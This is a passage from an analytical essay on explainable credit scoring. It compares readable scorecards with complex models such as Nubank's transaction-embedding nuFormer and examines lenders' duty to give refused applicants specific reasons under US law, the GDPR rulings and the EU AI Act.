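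Even the scorecard at the start of this section only partly passes this test. A 22-year-old can hardly have held a credit account for more than ten years, so the age of the oldest account partly stands in for the applicant's own age. The share of the limit in use stands in for financial strain. Lipton notes that people can improve such a ratio by asking for a higher limit and spending as before. If the refused applicant owes $8,500 on a limit of $10,000 and another bank raises her total limit to $30,000, her use falls to 28 percent and her score rises to 115, although she owes the same amount.

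Almost any feature that predicts default does so partly as a proxy for something else, so this condition is a matter of degree. Named features make it possible to judge whether what they stand in for is relevant to repayment and fair to use, but the lender still has to make that judgement.

### What readable credit models cost in accuracy

If readable models predicted default much less well, a lender would have a strong reason to give up ready meaning. The most detailed comparisons use the data that FICO released for a public competition in 2018. They cover about 10,000 applications for loans secured on a home, with 23 features for each. Chen and colleagues compared their model with many others, both on the original values and on values divided into classes, as in a scorecard. These are some of the AUROC values:

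| Model | Original values | Values in classes |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.771 | 0.801 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Neural network with two layers | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| Two-layer additive risk model | | 0.806 |

Out of 1,000 pairs of one borrower who defaulted and one who did not, the readable two-layer risk model would rank about 806 correctly and the boosted trees about 800. Results varied by about 25 pairs between test samples, so this difference is too small to show that the readable model is better. On these data, though, readability reduced accuracy little or not at all. Dividing the values into classes mattered more than the choice of model, since it raised the logistic regression's score by 30 pairs.

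Bücker and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion. They built a scorecard with 16 features and compared it with boosted trees, random forests (averages of many decision trees) and several other methods. The more complex methods did only slightly better. A logistic regression with smooth curves in place of classes did best, and it is still fairly easy to read because a person can look at the curve for each feature.

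Both comparisons started from features people had already prepared. An earlier paper from the competition, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), notes that each of the 23 features is interpretable and that most algorithms perform almost equally well on such data. The experiments therefore show that a complex model gains little once experts have turned credit histories into good features, but they did not test what a model might have found in the histories themselves. The applicants were also unusual, since about half of them defaulted.

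Other studies have found larger gaps. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring* reports that Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 methods on several credit datasets in 2015 and found that methods combining many models gained 3 to 5 AUROC points (one point is 0.01). Part of such a gap might come from how the simpler models were prepared. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, simply dividing the values into classes improved a logistic regression by 3 points. But the FICO data are only one dataset, and careful preparation may not always close the gap.

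Work by two Stanford professors also favours complex models. For *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) worked with FinRegLab, an American research centre, to test explanation tools from seven companies, along with several open-source tools, on a range of lending models built for the study. They checked whether the tools gave consistent answers about the same model. In an interview with Gilson (2022), *Trust but Verify*, Blattner said that the more complex models were more accurate and, to her surprise, more equal across demographic groups. She was cautiously optimistic about the explanation tools, provided that lenders choose the right one. She gave no figures in the interview for the gains in accuracy or equality, but the finding about equality is important because a lender that chooses a simple model for the sake of clear reasons might treat some groups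 worse.

AUROC is also incomplete because it measures only how well a model ranks people. A model could rank everyone correctly and still estimate every risk at twice its true level. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) therefore also compares a readable scoring system with boosted trees and other models on whether the predicted risks match the actual default rates and how useful the resulting decisions are.

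### Features learned from transaction records

The strongest evidence that hand-crafting features can lose useful information comes from Nubank, a digital bank that now learns features directly from its customers' transactions. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti et al., 2025) describes nuFormer, a model Nubank uses to predict whether customers will fall behind on payments if it raises their credit limits. The model it replaced used boosted trees and 291 features. Some were summaries of transactions, such as average spending over a period, and others came from elsewhere, such as credit bureau scores.

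nuFormer first turns each transaction into a short series of codes. One code says whether money came in or went out, another gives one of 21 ranges for the amount, and others give the month, day and weekday. The text of the transaction's description follows. A transaction takes about 14 codes on average, so the model can read roughly 146 of them within its limit of 2,048.

A transformer then learns to predict the next code in many customers' histories, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. At the end of a customer's history, the larger version of the transformer produces an embedding of 1,024 numbers. A second network turns the 291 hand-crafted features into another embedding, and a final network computes the risk of default from the two embeddings joined together. During the last stage of training, the program adjusts the transformer and the second network together, which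 the team calls *joint fusion*.

The raw inputs meet the requirement that people can recognise them. "A payment of about $30 to a pharmacy on a Tuesday in March" is clearer than many engineered features. But a single payment seldom explains the result, because the bank's decision depends on the pattern across many payments, which is summarised in 1,024 unnamed numbers. The second network also mixes the hand-crafted features before the final calculation, so they no longer contribute to the score separately.

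The bank measured the gain on 2 million test records from a later period than the 203 million training records. The new model's AUROC was 1.25 percent higher than the old model's in relative terms. If the old AUROC had been 0.800, the new one would be 0.810, and the model would rank about 10 more of every 1,000 pairs correctly. Braithwaite and colleagues say this is three times the usual gain from a successful new model at the bank, and it persisted over a further six months of data. Nubank reports relative gains of 1.81 percent for credit default in a second market and 2.23 percent for a lending task. It now uses the main model for all its customers in one market, more than 100 million people.

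These are a company's results on its own data, but the comparison is useful because the old model already used features that people had derived from transactions, and the team added no new source of data. At least some of the gain must therefore come from information that the hand-crafted features left out or that the old model could not use.

The hand-crafted features were still valuable. In a smaller experiment with 10 million records, a model with only these features scored 0.96 percent below the joint model, and a model with only the transactions scored 2.83 percent below it. The hand-crafted features had an advantage because they included bureau scores and other facts that do not appear in transactions. But the result suggests that a lender with good features of its own would lose more by dropping them than by doing without the embedding.

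Other financial companies are building similar systems. Braithwaite and colleagues describe PRAGMA, a 2026 model from Revolut that learns from customers' transactions, trading, communications and app use. Its developers tested it offline on six banking tasks. Visa's *TREASURE* (2025) learns to predict sixteen attributes of a customer's next transaction, and more specialised programs can use its embeddings. When one company supplies an embedding to another, the people making the final decision may know even less about what its numbers represent.

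Nubank also tested a less radical way to combine embeddings with named features, called *late fusion*, in which the team first trains the embedding and then gives it to a separate model alongside the 291 features. With boosted trees as that model, the gain was 0.97 percent, more than three quarters of the gain from joint fusion. The trees can use a bureau score directly, without another network mixing it with other facts first. A post-hoc method could still estimate how much the bureau score contributed, subject to the difficulties of explaining boosted trees. It could also estimate how many points of the model's score came from the embedding, but the lender would not be able to match those points to a fact.

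If the learned features work well, a bank may also drop the hand-crafted ones. Braithwaite and colleagues report that joint fusion made some of the hand-crafted transaction features redundant, and that they could remove 90 percent of those without losing performance. Removing features saves the bank the work of maintaining them, but also removes facts an employee could have cited to a customer.

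## What lenders must tell refused applicants

A bank that can no longer tell a customer which facts led to a refusal may be breaking the law. In the United States, refused applicants have a right to the specific reasons for the refusal. In the European Union, they can ask how an automated system used their data to reach its result. Lenders can meet these duties fairly easily when their models use features that people readily understand, and the American rules were written when lawmakers had little reason to imagine any other kind.

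### The American notice

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 at first banned only discrimination based on sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress extended the ban to race, religion, age and other grounds, and gave applicants a right to the reasons for a refusal. That right is now in the U.S. Code's *§ 1691. Scope of prohibition*. A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving her completed application. If it refuses her, it must either give its reasons in writing or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. Customers also have this right when a lender revokes or changes their existing credit. A statement of reasons is valid only if it contains the specific reasons for the lender's decision.

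A circular from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, describes two aims Congress had in requiring lenders to explain refusals (Federal Register, 2022). Lenders who know they must explain a refusal will find it harder to discriminate, and applicants who know the reasons can improve their credit or correct a mistake. Neither aim can be achieved unless the people who read the reasons understand them.

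Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the notice to give the principal reasons for the refusal. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, telling an applicant that she failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the notice must include every principal reason and accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. If an applicant passes the scorecard and a loan officer then refuses her because her employment is irregular, the notice must cite her irregular employment, not her worst-scoring feature.

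The model forms show what kind of reason the regulators had in mind. One form in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* is a checklist of 23 reasons, such as "length of employment", "bankruptcy" and "excessive obligations in relation to income", with a line for any other reason. A sample letter for lenders that use credit scoring gives four reasons, including "type of occupation" and "insufficient bank references". Each reason refers to something the applicant could recognise. A lender may not just tick the nearest item. For example, a lender that counts only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

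The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds duties when a decision relies on a report from a credit bureau. Under 15 U.S.C. § 1681m, the lender must disclose any credit score it used, name the bureau, and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. The lender must also list the key factors that lowered the score, in order of importance and normally no more than four. This list helps when a feature is the output of another model, like the external risk estimate in the FICO data. If that output is a credit score from a bureau, the applicant at least learns the main factors behind it. The lender must still give its own reasons for the refusal under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

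### Choosing a reason and naming it

Lenders may choose the principal reasons in several ways. One method described in the commentary compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and another compares them with the average for all applicants. The law accepts either method, though the choice can change the order of the reasons, as with the invented scorecard.

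Both methods are plain arithmetic, so they work on unnamed numbers too. The invented lender whose formula was 50 + 8e₁ − 5e₂ + 2e₃ gave an applicant 45 points when the pass mark was 50. Suppose that people who just passed had average values of 1.4, 2 and −0.1:

```
                      8e₁     -5e₂     2e₃    score
applicant            12.0    -15.0    -2.0     45
average just passed  11.2    -10.0    -0.2     51
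difference           +0.8     -5.0    -1.8     -6
```

The principal reason is e₂, followed by e₃. The lender has selected its reasons by an approved method, but it still has to write them down.

A notice that gives only "e₂" as the reason for refusal would probably be invalid, although neither the Act nor the regulation mentions features that nobody can name. The lender might argue that e₂ is the factor it actually scored and that the commentary does not require it to explain how or why a factor counted. But the commentary does require it to *describe* the factor, and the label "e₂" describes nothing. Such a notice would also defeat the purposes of the Act, since the applicant could not look for a mistake and nobody could recognise a discriminatory ground.

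### Two circulars and their withdrawal

In Circular 2022-03, released in May 2022, the CFPB concluded that lenders may not use complex algorithms if doing so means they cannot give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. It also concluded that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence. A footnote in the Federal Register text says that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to validate them, and warns that this may be impossible for less interpretable models.

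The CFPB wrote about opacity and complexity in general and did not separately discuss features that have no known meaning. Its conclusion covers both problems, because it depends only on whether the lender can state the reasons for a refusal. A lender with a million named features and a lender with three unnamed ones would both be in breach if they could not state their reasons accurately.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) addressed how specific the reasons must be. If an algorithm refuses someone because of her profession, the CFPB thought that "insufficient projected income" would probably not satisfy the law, even if the lender believed that the profession mattered because of future income. If a lender cuts a customer's limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the notice would need details such as the type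 of shop or goods. The Federal Trade Commission alleged a similar practice in 2008, when it claimed that the lender CompuCredit had reduced credit lines partly because customers used their cards at places such as pawn shops and nightclubs.

An American lender with a model like Nubank's nuFormer would struggle to follow these examples. If it gave "your transactions" as the reason, the applicant would learn nothing, because the same reason would apply to every refusal. To be more specific, the lender would have to know which pattern in her payments had lowered the score, and the embedding does not show this. The lender could use a post-hoc method to find the most influential payments, but it would then have to show that the method was accurate, and the list might still not reveal what those payments had in common.

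Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other documents, and its *Withdrawn Guidance* still listed them as withdrawn in June 2026. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) reported that the withdrawals were not necessarily final, because the CFPB was still reviewing its guidance. According to the National Consumer Law Center's summary, the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) does not dispute the content of any of the documents.

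The duty to give specific reasons survived the withdrawal of the circulars because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. The circulars were only statements of policy and created no obligations. In August 2026 the official commentary still required lenders to describe the factors they had actually scored, and the warning against ticking the nearest item is in the regulation's appendix. But the regulator no longer says explicitly that lenders may not use a model whose reasons they cannot give. Anyone making that case now has to argue from the older texts. I think the argument is strong, but the regulator's interest in making it also matters, and the withdrawal gives lenders some reason to expect less interest.

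### The European rulings

European law bases the duty to explain on the automated processing of personal data rather than on the refusal of credit. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 15 entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision.

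Credit bureaus can also be subject to these rules. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, rejecting the argument that the bureau only calculates the score and the bank decides. The case, C-634/21, concerned the German bureau SCHUFA. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA about the score it had supplied. SCHUFA explained in outline how it calculates scores but withheld the details as a trade secret. Without this ruling, an applicant could face a bank that does not know how the score was calculated and a bureau that has no duty to tell her.

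The ruling determined who has to explain a decision but left open what counts as an explanation. The Court addressed this in February 2025 in case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because an automated assessment found her credit inadequate. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach that result.

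The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must submit the information to the authority or the court, which then weighs the secret against her right of access.

The Court therefore distinguished disclosure from explanation, but it attributed the problem with a formula to its complexity. The three-term formula with e₁, e₂ and e₃ is simple, yet it would not inform the applicant either. The Court's requirement that the explanation be intelligible covers this formula, although its remark about complexity does not.

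A lender could follow its suggestion about different data even with an inscrutable model, because Felten's what-if test still works. The lender could truthfully say, "With 300 euros more income a month, you would have passed", without knowing what e₂ records. So European law may accept some explanations of models whose learned features have no ready meaning, as long as their inputs are meaningful. American law is stricter here, because the notice must describe the factors the lender scored, and income may not have been the main one.

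The what-if answer works best when the model uses a few familiar inputs. A history of 146 transactions can change in countless ways, and most of those changes would not help the applicant understand the decision. "You would have passed if you had not bought coffee on 14 March" might accurately describe what the model does without showing her the principle behind it. The Court did not have to decide such a case, but its demand for the principles actually applied suggests that one isolated change would not always be enough.

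### Credit scoring under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except for systems that detect fraud. Developers of high-risk systems must document them and make them transparent enough that the businesses using them can interpret their output. Although the Act does not require every internal feature to have a name, it comes closer than the GDPR to regulating inscrutability, because a loan officer cannot interpret an output if nobody can tell her what it is based on.

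Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them in a way they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the business that made the decision to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so it may add little to the GDPR for fully automated refusals. It could matter more when a loan officer makes the final decision with the help of a score, because Article 22 of the GDPR covers only solely automated decisions.

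The high-risk rules were due to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. As the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendments took effect on 27 July and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to listed uses such as credit scoring, and the later one to AI in regulated products. Because Article 86 depends on the high-risk classification, it is doubtful whether applicants can make much use of it before December 2027. Until then they have to rely mainly on the GDPR and the two rulings.

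### A list of factors and a file of weights

Suppose a lender offers a refused applicant either a short list of reasons ("late payment; share of credit limit in use") or a file with every weight in the neural network it used to assess her.

| Rule | The list of factors | The file of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Enough, if these were the principal factors | Not enough |
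| Fair Credit Reporting Act, key factors | Enough for this item, if they are in order of their effect on the bureau's score | Not enough |
| GDPR, after the Austrian ruling | A good start, but she must also learn how the lender used the data | Not enough |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Probably covers the main elements, but not the role of the system | Not enough |

Disclosing the weights would not satisfy American law, however few there were, because they are the same for every applicant, including those the lender accepted, and so cannot be the reasons for refusing this one. If the lender also gave the applicant her own inputs, she could in principle recompute her score exactly, but she would still have no statement of the principal factors. Under the GDPR, the weights and inputs together would be a complex formula with its steps written out, which is what the Court rejected.

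The short list conveys far less information than the weights, and a lender can compile it without revealing a trade secret. The law requires information the applicant can use, and the list meets that requirement better because she already knows what a late payment is. A list that read "e₂; e₃" would be just as short but would fail because it would mean nothing to her. The weights could still help a court-appointed expert check whether the list was true.

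### Correct reasons that do not help

The American rules require lenders only to name the factor, and an applicant often needs more than that to judge whether it was a fair ground. Under the commentary, a lender can cite "length of residence" without saying whether the period was too short. On the scorecard that Winnie Taylor described, an applicant who had lived at the same address for two years scored lower than one who had just moved in. If the lender cited length of residence, the first applicant would probably conclude that she should have stayed longer, misunderstanding the rule even though the notice was correct. A European-style explanation could prevent this by telling her how a different period would have affected her score.

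Other factors are clear but seem to have nothing to do with credit. The commentary gives the example of "age of automobile", which a lender must disclose even if the applicant cannot see why it predicts repayment. Felten's lender could likewise write "colour of socks" and meet the requirement for specific reasons. In a footnote to the 2023 circular, the CFPB argued that specific reasons matter even more in such cases, because lenders need not explain the connection. Specific reasons do help, since a woman who learns that her old car counted against her can complain or try another lender. But she cannot tell whether the car is a sound sign of financial trouble or a coincidence in the lender's data. The notice also doesn't prove that the lender has considered this question, which Grant, Behrends and Basl believe is part of what decision-makers owe her.

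Congress hoped that having to give reasons would discourage discrimination. This is most likely to work when a reason looks bad once written down, as "you shopped at a pawn shop" does, but a proxy can look harmless. Suppose the lender that deducts 30 points from people in small villages sends a refused applicant a notice with the words "size of municipality". The notice names the factor accurately, and she can check the fact because she knows how big her village is. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act separately forbids discrimination, and the CFPB stressed that a properly disclosed factor may still be unlawful. But she has only her own score, and the average gap of 18 points between the two ethnic groups appears only when somebody compares the scores of many applicants.
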